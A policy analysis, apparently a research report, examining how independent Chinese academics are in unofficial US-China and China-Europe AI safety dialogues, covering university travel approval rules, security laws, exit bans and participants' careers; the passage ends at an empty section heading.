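# How independent Chinese academics are in international AI safety dialogue

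## What unofficial AI talks with China are, and three views of who is speaking

Since 2019, Chinese scientists, policy scholars and retired officials have met Western counterparts in private to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Topics range from military software that mistakes a civilian ship for a target to AI systems that escape human control. Some meetings end with a joint statement signed by participants from both sides. Others produce a glossary, recommendations to governments, or nothing public. None of these outcomes binds a government. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, of 12 separate series of talks between China and the West.

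Observers disagree about whose views the Chinese participants express. Most of these participants work at universities and institutes where the party-state (the Chinese government and the Communist Party that directs it) has considerable influence. When a professor from Tsinghua University in Beijing signs a statement about runaway AI, the statement may reflect the professor's own opinion, the government's opinion, or an idea the government wants someone else to try out first.

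### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. The United States and China held one such meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The official track revived in 2026. That September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides would establish a China-US AI Dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for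 AI dialogue* (2026).

Track II means unofficial talks among people who hold no government post or who speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5, serving officials also take part, in a private capacity. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014), a study for a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found no firm rule for telling the two apart. One series of US-China nuclear talks began in 2004 as Track II with a few officials present and became Track 1.5 because more and more officials attended.

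A back channel, by contrast, is secret contact between people whom their governments have sent. Henry Kissinger's hidden trips to Beijing in the early 1970s are the usual example. Specialists use the term loosely (a primer from USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, applies it to both Track 1.5 and Track II), and journalists apply it to any quiet meeting. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, following the Financial Times, called this a secret channel of diplomacy. Governments knew about the meetings, but unless they also sent the participants, these were closed-door Track II talks rather than a back channel.

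The name "Track Two" dates from a 1981 article by the American diplomat Joseph Montville and a colleague, William Davidson, who described such contact as "always open minded, often altruistic". Wheeler, who quotes them, treats this as an aspiration and says the talks don't require it. Peter Jones, who has run unofficial dialogues between Iranians and Americans, gives a more practical description in CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue*, a 2021 post on a University of Ottawa blog. In his account, the participants are influential but "relatively free-thinking". They stop repeating official positions, look at the problem together, and over many meetings come to see it differently. Officials may use the results when they are ready for something new. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks with Tsinghua, made the same point to Hass from the government's perspective,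 saying that participants explore ideas rather than policies and that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out.

Under this ideal, participants should be free enough to speak their minds and close enough to power that somebody listens, but these aims conflict. USIP's experts think both unofficial tracks work best with some connection to the formal policy process. Scott Kennedy, who runs talks with China for another Washington think tank, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that such talks need some government support on both sides to work at all. Jones's textbook, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, allows for participants ranging from people with no official ties to people very close to their governments. So past government service does not disqualify a participant, whether it was in a Chinese ministry or the Pentagon.

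### The main series

- Brookings and CISS, since October 2019. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS) bring together experts on technology and national security to discuss military AI. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe the first three rounds, which took place in Beijing, in Munich and online. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) puts the total at nine by February 2024, and Brookings (2025) at 11 by the following January. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, was by then leading the American side.
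- International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since October 2023. The participants are mostly senior scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work in Canada. The organiser is the Safe AI Forum. Its former parent organisation, FAR.AI, gives the first three meetings in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*: Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice that September. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* adds Shanghai, in July 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* speaks of five sessions.
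- CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, 2024 to 2025. CISS and this Geneva mediation organisation held four China-Europe meetings on AI and international security. Participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities, as Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.
- Digital economy dialogue, since 2019. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs it with the China-U.S. Green Fund, its Chinese partner since 2022. AI is one subject among several, along with chips and wireless networks. The eighth round met in Beijing in October 2025. National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names a Chinese delegation of professors, company executives and officers of trade associations.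 Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, leads the American team.

All of these talks have some connection to governments. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the Brookings talks. China Focus takes this as a sign that the organisers meant the talks to run independently of official relations. But this funding covers only the meetings, and CISS also does research commissioned by Chinese ministries, including the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. CISS's summary of the China-Europe series recommends inviting defence and foreign policy representatives as observers, which would move those talks towards Track 1.5. The digital economy delegations addressed their recommendations to both governments and asked for a formal link to Track I.

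### Three views

People who have negotiated with the Chinese state tend to expect less of it than people who attend the unofficial talks. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, and Kimmel did not ask who speaks for whom. Still, the gap in expectations is a fair introduction to the disagreement over that question, on which there are three views.

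The spokesman view is that Chinese participants deliver the state's message. Based on numerous dialogues in Asia and South Asia, Jones wrote in 2021 that the people Beijing sends are "present only to deliver a message". The China-Canada meeting that prompted his post looked to him like a lobbying campaign, in which Chinese officials, some with unofficial titles, told influential Canadians how Ottawa could regain China's favour. His view is hard to dismiss, because someone whose job depends on the state gains little by improvising in front of foreigners. However, Jones relied on press reports for the Canadian meeting, and his post does not discuss AI or scientists.

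On the semi-autonomous expert view, participants form and voice their own judgments within limits set by the state. Carnegie Endowment (2025) leans this way in its account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute. It attributes the network to years of positioning by "policy entrepreneurs", people who work from outside formal power to turn an idea into policy. It names Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet. If that history is right, ideas moved from the experts to the state, since spokesmen would not have needed to campaign for years for something the state already wanted. But "outside formal power" fits a former vice minister only loosely, and Carnegie is itself involved in unofficial talks. Scott Singer, who co-directs its China AI Initiative,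 convenes Track II dialogues, according to the author's note to Singer (2026), a commentary on US-China AI diplomacy.

On this view, Chinese participants have autonomy, but it is limited. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than Americans and thought this might restrict what they could say, but saw no reason to exclude the Chinese participants. Fynn Heide later acted on that advice by co-founding the Safe AI Forum.

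The sanctioned channel view, which sits between the other two, is that the state lets Chinese participants test or signal positions that it can later disown. Wheeler's study of nuclear talks describes most elements of this arrangement. Chinese participants told Americans that they hold regular coordination sessions beforehand. Someone in the system reviews and approves prepared remarks, and both sides can use the talks to try out proposals. Wheeler adds that Americans do not know how much further the Communist Party's control goes.

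The United States also uses unofficial talks for official purposes. After China suspended military talks with the United States in 2022, American officials "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume them, then took the matter back into formal negotiation. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, describes this in the NPR report. Before half a dozen very senior retired American officers met Chinese counterparts in Beijing in November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked them to sound out the other side, according to The Wire China. It would be odd if Chinese professors never did the same for their government.

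Each view leads one to expect different things.

| Where to look | Spokesman view | Semi-autonomous expert view | Sanctioned channel view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statements compared with published policy | They stay inside it | They go further on technical matters, in line with the signer's earlier work | They go further where the government is weighing a move |
| Timing | Wording changes after the official line changes | Wording changes with the research, whatever the diplomatic calendar | New ideas turn up shortly before official talks |
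| Disagreement within the Chinese delegation | None in front of foreigners | Open, at least on technical points | Little on the idea under test |
| Afterwards, at home | Participants report how the message went down | Participants lobby officials, and often fail | Officials study the foreign reaction, then adopt the idea or drop it |
| Someone goes too far | That person loses the seat | That person gets away with a good deal, then hits a limit and pays for it | The government disowns the idea and keeps the person |

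A single observation will seldom show which view is right. Suppose Chinese scientists sign a statement that goes well beyond Chinese policy. That is evidence against the spokesman view but fits both of the others, and choosing between them requires knowing where the idea came from. It is probably the signers' own if they had been publishing it for years, but it may not be if it first appeared a month before a summit. Silence from Beijing doesn't help, because the government would keep quiet whether it was tolerating an expert or testing an idea.

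Different views may also be true of different people, or of the same dialogue in different years. The best example is Jones's own account of unofficial meetings between Iranians and Americans. For a long time, the Iranians did little more than make statements. Then, in President Obama's second term, the leaders of both countries became serious about a nuclear deal. The participants changed quickly, and the meetings began to supply ideas for the official negotiations.

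### Four questions inside "independent"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a participant's independence as a single property, when it involves at least four questions: who chose the participant to attend, who decides what they say, whom they report to afterwards, and what happens if they go beyond what the authorities will accept.

An academic can be independent in some ways and not in others, as an invented case shows. Professor Lin works on machine learning at a university in Beijing. A Western organiser who has read her papers invites her by name. Her university checks her opening remarks and has her cut a sentence about export controls, but in the discussion afterwards she says what she thinks and at one point contradicts a colleague from Shanghai. Back home, she writes a two-page report for the university, which passes it to a ministry. If she had signed something that embarrassed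 the government, she would have kept her job but waited a long time for permission to travel again.

No one in government gave Lin her seat, and she mostly speaks for herself. But a ministry learns what she heard, and she can depart from the official line only once. An observer who heard only her opening remarks would call her a spokesman, one who stayed for the argument would call her an expert, and one who saw only the two pages would have good reason to call her a channel.

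The same questions apply to Westerners, and asking them shows that some of the evidence people cite against the Chinese is weak. One example is that Chinese participants report home. USIP's experts want non-government participants to share what they learn with officials, so a Chinese professor who briefs a ministry is following ordinary Track II practice, though whether the professor could refuse is a separate question. Penalties also exist on both sides. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse American or Chinese participants of improper dealings with an adversary, which could damage their careers.

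The two sides differ more sharply in how much they control what people say. In the nuclear talks that Wheeler studied, American delegates quite often disagreed with one another in front of the Chinese, and no office in the United States kept track of all the nuclear dialogues. American participants suspected that Beijing did far more tracking and coordinating, and Chinese remarks about coordination sessions gave this suspicion some support.

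### One recommendation, three readings

One recommendation in the digital economy agreement of October 2025 is a good test case. Both delegations recommended that the two countries set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The dialogue would include leading laboratories and AI safety experts, and would be kept separate from the usual pressures of the relationship.

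If the Chinese signatories were spokesmen, then the Chinese government already favoured such a dialogue, and American diplomats could have proposed it the following week with some hope of agreement. The text would be little evidence of how worried Chinese specialists are. If the signatories were experts speaking for themselves, then a group of well-placed people in China think the problem is serious enough for a dialogue of its own, but their government has promised nothing, and what matters next is who in Beijing listens to them. If they were a sanctioned channel, then the Chinese government was using the recommendation to see how Americans would respond, and it could drop the idea without having to withdraw it.

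Misunderstanding whom a speaker represents does harm even when everyone in the room is sincere. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence some of their counterparts have, because trust suffers when an institution acts against what its own people said in the talks. An American who thought Professor Lin spoke for Beijing would feel cheated when Beijing acted differently, and might blame her.

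## Rules that bind Chinese academics who deal with foreigners

Professor Lin would have had to do paperwork before the trip, probably the previous winter. Staff of Chinese public universities who go abroad for work travel under the same kind of system as government officials. *中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (2017), a short guide to that system from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes four controls. A higher authority approves the purpose of the trip. An authorised department checks the traveller's criminal record, work and character. A passport office then issues a separate passport for official business, and the employer takes it back once the traveller is home.

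### Attending a meeting abroad

Each university writes its own version of the procedure. One of the most detailed is the 2024 travel rules of Nankai University, a public university in Tianjin (*南开大学因公出国（境）管理办法*). They cover all staff, whether or not they belong to the Communist Party, including foreigners, postdoctoral researchers and rehired retired professors.

Universities cap the number of trips, so a traveller first needs a place in the annual plan. Under Beijing Institute of Technology's *教职工因公出国（境）办理流程* (2025), staff of the computer science school submit their trips for the next year at the end of each year. The school and the university review the list and send it to a higher authority. A researcher who gets an unexpected invitation has to take over a colleague's unused place, with a note signed by both the colleague and the head of the travelling party.

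Nankai asks for a formal invitation letter from an institution in the country concerned, stating the purpose, the dates and who pays. The inviter's rank should match the guest's. If the host has a "special or complex" background, the university examines the request more closely or passes it to a higher authority. Academics would presumably get approval more easily for a young non-profit's AI safety meeting if a well-known university co-hosted it.

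Suppose Lin worked at Nankai and the meeting ran from 10 to 14 September 2026. By about 20 July, her faculty would have to post her name, itinerary, invitation and funding where colleagues could read them, and leave the notice up for at least five working days. Trips that involve secrets are exempt from this requirement. The notice may reveal part of a guest list that the organisers keep confidential. Lin would attend a briefing, sign some papers and apply by 27 July, 45 days before the meeting. Her faculty, the party committee above it and the university leader in charge of foreign affairs would all have to agree. A dean would need the approval of the head of the university's party committee.

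The party committee has a substantive role. Nankai makes each unit's party committee responsible for its travellers, and tells the unit's leaders to examine the purpose, necessity, funding and security risks of every trip. China University of Petroleum (Beijing)'s *加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国工作实施细则* (2017) names the university's party secretary as the first person responsible for foreign affairs work. Universities differ in how visible they make the party's role. The flow chart in Tsinghua University's *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*, for trips under 90 days, sends an ordinary professor's application through the faculty's foreign affairs staff and the international office, with no separate step for a party committee, though party officials may hold some of those posts.

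Nankai refers a case to a higher level if the meeting touches on "important sensitive questions" or the country is sensitive. The rules don't list these questions, so a professor who wants to discuss AI and nuclear command has to guess or ask whether the topic counts.

Lin would travel on the official passport, since using a private one for work without permission is an offence under the rules. She could not add a city or stay an extra day. She would hand the passport in by 21 September. By 14 October she would post a trip report for colleagues to read, and her faculty would hold a debriefing and file a numbered record of it. Tsinghua's deadlines are nearly the same, with seven days for the passport and a month for the report. Tsinghua staff with access to secrets also sign a confidentiality promise before they leave and fill in another form when they return.

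Someone who breaks Nankai's rules can lose the right to apply for further trips and have to pay for the last one. Party members can also be punished under the Party's disciplinary regulations. Peking University's notice on official trips abroad, *关于进一步加强因公临时出访管理、严格遵守外事纪律的通知*, quotes these regulations, which say that a member who causes harm by overstaying or changing route can receive a warning or, in serious cases, lose party posts.

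Beijing Normal University staff must submit an application before joining a foreign conference, even online. The university's *教师因公参加境外线上国际会议申报指南* (2021) explains how to apply for online conferences.

Much of this regulation concerns money rather than speech. Nankai's text forbids tourism at public expense, detours, accompanying spouses and gifts within the travelling party. Central guidance from 2016 also directed universities to treat academic exchange more generously than other official travel. East China Normal University's *华东师范大学关于加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国管理办法* (2016) presents this separate treatment as support for researchers who work with foreigners. At Nankai, an administrator visiting one country normally gets five days at most, while researchers may stay as long as the work requires.

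Nankai's travel rules require approval before anyone takes classified material abroad, but they do not require travellers to submit the text of their remarks. Tsinghua's travel form does not require this either. It covers the itinerary, the invitation, the necessity of the trip and the political affiliation of family members. In the nuclear talks that Wheeler studied, someone did approve prepared remarks. If the same happens in AI talks, the requirement comes from somewhere other than these travel procedures.

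### Hosting foreigners in China

The state scrutinizes meetings held in mainland China more closely. Tsinghua University's *国际会议正式报批管理* counts any forum, seminar or exchange there with participants from two or more countries as an international meeting, and this includes small closed-door dialogues. No part of the university may hold such a meeting, or promise one to a foreign partner, before it is approved. The application goes from the faculty to the international office and then to an authority above the university. Some meetings also need a risk assessment from the head of the faculty.

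Universities cannot approve their own international meetings, according to China University of Mining and Technology's *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*, which follows education ministry documents. The State Council, China's cabinet, decides on the largest and most sensitive meetings, and the education ministry decides on the rest, including bilateral ones. If the subject is sensitive or ideological, or the guests include members of Western parliaments, the education ministry must first get written opinions from the foreign ministry or other departments.

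Tsinghua classes a meeting as "major" if the organisers invite a serving or former foreign official of vice-ministerial rank or above. Colin Kahl of the Brookings talks, a former under secretary of defense, would probably qualify. Peking University's *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019), written for its School of International Studies, says that in principle organisers should not invite serving foreign officials, soldiers or diplomats, or former political leaders. Organisers who must invite them have to make a separate request. A Track 1.5 meeting on a Chinese campus therefore needs more permission than a Track II meeting.

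Scientists face slightly looser rules than policy scholars. The rules of China University of Mining and Technology (2024) let organisers of natural science meetings with fewer than 30 foreign guests and no sensitive political content skip the advance notice, though they still need approval. But the same rules require organisers to find out beforehand who will speak and what they will say, and to guard against "ideological risk". If a foreign non-governmental organisation takes part, organisers must also register its activity, a requirement that would cover most of the Western bodies that run AI dialogues.

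A dialogue at a Chinese public university therefore has the state's consent. Foreign participants can be fairly sure that someone in authority knew the subject and the participants' names. The content check gives organisers a reason to steer speakers away from subjects that could cause trouble, but it is much less restrictive than a script, and nobody can approve a professor's answers to questions in advance.

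### Laws on intelligence and secrets

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is one of three national laws that apply more widely than the travel rules. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law therefore supports an intelligence officer who asks a professor returning from Geneva who else was at the meeting.

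Lawyers dispute how far the duty goes, mostly as it applies to companies. In 2018, lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued in a declaration for American regulators, written for the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, that Chinese law does not let the state order a company to plant spying devices. They cited the law's protection of people's lawful rights and interests. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this reading missed the practical question of whether a court would back anyone who refused a demand. Clarke's point applies at least as strongly to a professor, who has less legal support than Huawei, though the existence of the duty does not show how often the agencies use it.

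The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law expanded the range of material that it is a crime to pass to foreign spies. Besides state secrets, the law now covers other documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. The phrase could be read narrowly, to cover only material that a foreign intelligence service would want and that someone obtained for one, or broadly enough to include an unpublished survey of Chinese AI laboratories. Cautious scholars will plan for the broad reading, because the state security authorities interpret the phrase before any court does.

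The revised secrecy law of 2024 adds protection for "work secrets", which are matters short of state secrets whose release would have some adverse effect. People with access to state secrets need approval to leave the country. These rules most restrict academics who advise the government, because they have the most to keep confidential. Those academics, such as a professor who has seen a draft AI regulation, are also the people foreigners want to meet. A computer scientist with no ministry contacts can talk much more freely but knows less about what the government intends.

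### Exit bans and advice not to travel

*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, distinguishes a university's refusal to approve a trip from a legal ban on leaving China. The refusal is an internal matter for the employer, whereas border officers enforce the ban, and only after a competent authority has imposed it.

New rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed them in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets government departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological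 security. Under Article 6, they must receive written reasons and information about how to appeal, unless giving these could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In those cases, a scholar might first hear of the ban at passport control.

Song and Guan read Article 4 narrowly. They argue that a person must have broken a rule, and that the authorities may not stop anyone because of occupation or employer alone. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, reads the article more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export control law. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

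Song and Guan's reading of the technology clause is better supported by its wording, which does require a violation. This may make little difference to a scholar because, as they note, an older law already lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. They also advise companies to ask whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and they name AI researchers among the staff who need particular care. Explaining in a safety dialogue how one tested a model for dangerous abilities could raise that question.

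The authorities were restricting travel before the new rules. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who still went were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. This was advice, but it was hard to ignore because it came from the government. By May 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) summarises that report for a Taiwanese outlet and adds that key university researchers and nuclear scientists already faced exit limits.

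In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now needed permission even for a short holiday. Another Taiwanese summary, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the families of all the restricted specialists were covered. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), officials' fears of losing technology and talent grew after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. CISTEC mentions press reports that in March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China.

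These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, but they agree that the restrictions are meant to keep know-how and people from leaving. None describes a ban on anyone for warning about AI. The restrictions still change who can come to the dialogues. Engineers who build the most advanced Chinese models now need more permission than most policy professors, so Western participants will probably meet fewer of the people who could say what those models do.

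### Complaint and punishment

In March 2021 Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, objected to the rules in a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main political advisory body, of which he was a member. His proposal is some of the best evidence on how the rules work. He wrote that some institutes required two people to approve a meeting with foreigners, demanded a detailed report afterwards, and forbade experts to meet the same foreigner more than twice a year. South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* reports that some scholars had missed conferences because approval came too late.

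The limit on repeat meetings would especially harm Track II, which depends on the same people meeting many times. Some institutes applied it in 2021, but neither Nankai's nor Tsinghua's procedure contains it. The long-running Brookings series also shows that some Chinese institutions can sustain a dialogue.

In 2001 the education ministry let six universities, including Peking University, approve their own international conferences, but it took that power back in 2007. Jia wanted think tanks and institutes to have the same authority, with compulsory approval only for the few scholars who handle confidential information. "Excessive management is undesirable," he wrote. He argued, in terms an official could agree with, that experts cut off from foreigners give the government worse advice.

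Jia does not seem to have suffered for it. Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts* describes how, in March 2022, he still sat on the advisory body's standing committee and was asking for looser control over non-government efforts to explain China abroad. So an insider could criticise the system in public, at least through an approved channel and in the name of serving the state better.

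Chinese academics can lose their jobs and be detained for criticising Xi Jinping. Tsinghua suspended Xu Zhangrun, a law professor, in 2019 after he published essays attacking Xi's rule. Police detained Xu for six days in July 2020, and the university dismissed him that month. Even private criticism may be risky. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group. Zhu's rank did not protect him, although he had been deputy director of a leading state institute. His case gives Chinese participants in closed-door meetings with foreigners good reason to be cautious, even when the organiser promises confidentiality.

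### From the rules to the meeting room

The rules show what the state can do, but they are much weaker evidence of what it does in a given meeting. They also don't separate the three views well, because a spokesman, a semi-autonomous expert and a person testing an idea for the government would all fill in the same form and hand back their passports. Under these rules, a Chinese professor does not simply travel as a private citizen, though some Western hosts may find that picture attractive. Two of the four questions about independence are who chose the participant and whom they report to afterwards, and the employer and often the Party have a formal role in both. The travel rules mostly don't cover who decides what the participant says.

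Punishments are harder to interpret because they depend so much on the subject. Xu and Zhu got into trouble over Xi, and Taiwan and the Party's right to rule are also dangerous topics. The risk that AI might escape human control may be a permitted subject, on which a scholar can go beyond official policy with little risk of punishment. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give some support for this in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. They found it credible when CnAISDA's leaders said that the government backs the network, and they thought that a speech by Xi might show the network's influence on the leadership. A scientist who warns of catastrophe at a meeting in Venice is therefore taking a much smaller risk than Xu did.

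This weakens the popular argument that the scientists must be independent because signing such warnings takes courage. It doesn't show that they are insincere, since people can believe what their government allows them to say. A harder test would be a subject on which safety conflicts with something Beijing wants more. Singer and colleagues report that the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth, and that CnAISDA has no apparent role in testing Chinese models at home. A professor who told foreigners that a named Chinese company should delay a model, or that China's armed forces were using AI recklessly, would reveal more about the limits on what academics can say than further statements about humanity's shared future would.

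Self-censorship biases the record because it usually goes unrecorded. If a scholar drops a sentence from her talk because she remembers what happened to a colleague, there is no refused permit or news report to show it. The small number of AI scholars who have been punished could therefore mean that the state tolerates them, or that they have learned what not to say. Vague rules encourage self-censorship, because a professor who cannot tell whether a topic is "sensitive" will often avoid it. Nobody knows how much goes unsaid for this reason.

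### Constraints on Western participants

Western participants also face constraints. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see unofficial talks as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and that AI companies may keep their staff away for fear of leaking technical insights to rivals. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers set rules against sharing technical specifics. An employee of a leading American laboratory may therefore be less free to discuss how its models work than a Chinese professor is to discuss published research. Funders have a quieter influence because they can decline to pay for the next meeting.

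American law also sets limits. People with security clearances must report foreign travel in advance, and must also report close and continuing contacts with foreigners. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, though published research is generally exempt. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments that are in a dispute with the United States. Nobody has ever been convicted under it, but hostile politicians can still accuse people of violating it.

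US prosecutors have also pursued academics with ties to China. In January 2021 they charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing such ties, and a year later they dropped the case. The university paid for his defence. After that, scholars of Chinese origin in the United States had reason to wonder whether a trip to Beijing was worth the risk.

Still, Chinese academics face a different kind of constraint from American ones. An American professor without a security clearance needs no government approval to attend a meeting in Shanghai, and can criticise the president there without expecting to lose a passport. An American whose employer objects can change employers, but a Chinese professor who moves from Nankai to Tsinghua faces much the same paperwork, imposed by the same state.

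## Careers and employers of the Chinese participants

IDAIS names 47 people who have signed its statements, and 17 belong to institutions in mainland China. If each person is counted once, six have posts at Tsinghua, three at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), two at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one each at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other four come from companies. Nobody on the list has a job in a Chinese ministry or a Communist Party organ.

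Job titles are a poor indicator of how close the participants are to the government. One of the six at Tsinghua is a former vice minister, and another advises the cabinet.

### Former officials and security scholars

Fu Ying, the founding chairperson of CISS, has had the most political career of the group. She joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and stayed for 35 years. According to CISS's *FU Ying*, she was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom before she became a vice minister in 2009. From 2013 to 2018 she was the spokesperson for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee.

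CISS opened in November 2018. Fu was vice-chair of the same committee until 2023, according to a Paris Peace Forum biography, so she held a state post when the Brookings talks began in 2019 and for several years afterwards. Although the Chinese legislature has little power of its own over foreign policy, her post made those early rounds closer to Track 1.5, on a strict definition, than their name suggests. She had left the legislature by the time she signed her first IDAIS statement, in March 2024. The IDAIS list gives no post for her or for Dan Baer, a former American ambassador who signed in Venice.

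Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had a similar career at a lower rank. CISS's *XIAO Qian* describes eleven years with the foreign ministry, including postings to Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2015 she moved to the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee, which Fu then chaired, and her work there included tasks related to the spokesperson's office. In January 2019 she joined Tsinghua, where she helped establish CISS and the university's Institute for AI International Governance.

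Xiao, a regular participant in the talks, is now also dean of Tsinghua's Office of International Affairs, which handles her colleagues' applications to travel and to host foreigners. She knows what the talks are for, which may help those colleagues. A sceptic would point out that the university has put a former diplomat in charge of its foreign contacts.

Other CISS scholars have held positions at Western institutions. Sun Chenghao, who heads its programme on the United States and Europe, was a visiting scholar at Yale Law School in 2024 and a visiting fellow at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2025, according to ChinaFile. Lyu Jinghua is a retired colonel of the People's Liberation Army who worked on US-China defence relations at its Academy of Military Science. Lyu left the army in 2016, spent a period at the Carnegie Endowment, and joined the staff of the Centre for Humanitarian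 Dialogue in 2021, while also holding a guest post at CISS. The Centre and CISS ran the China-Europe meetings, so Lyu is affiliated with both organisers. A mediator might value that, but it makes "the Chinese side" harder to define.

### Policy advisers

Xue Lan took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. His biography at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, where he is dean, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, a title the premier gives to outside advisers, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. A 2026 University of Hong Kong conference page still listed him as a counsellor. His honours include a Changjiang professorship from the education ministry and a national medal for innovation.

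The same biography lists Xue as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, so he has ties to the institutions on both sides of the CISS talks. His background in the United States complicates any reading of his cabinet post as evidence of control. A suspicious official in Beijing would see divided loyalties in someone with an American doctorate, an American teaching career and a fellowship at a Washington think tank.

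Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, and a member of the United Nations advisory body on AI. He has also advised UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He sits on the national AI governance committee that Xue chairs. An older CISS profile lists him as running a centre on AI ethics at BAAI.

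This overlap is easy to miss from abroad. An observer who sees support for an idea from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, a Beijing safety institute and a national committee may count four institutions, though all the support could come from Zeng. The same few people also lead CnAISDA, so its agreement with any of them adds little evidence of wider support. Foreign organisers who want to know how widely Chinese specialists hold a view should count people and ask about their students and rivals.

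### Eminent scientists

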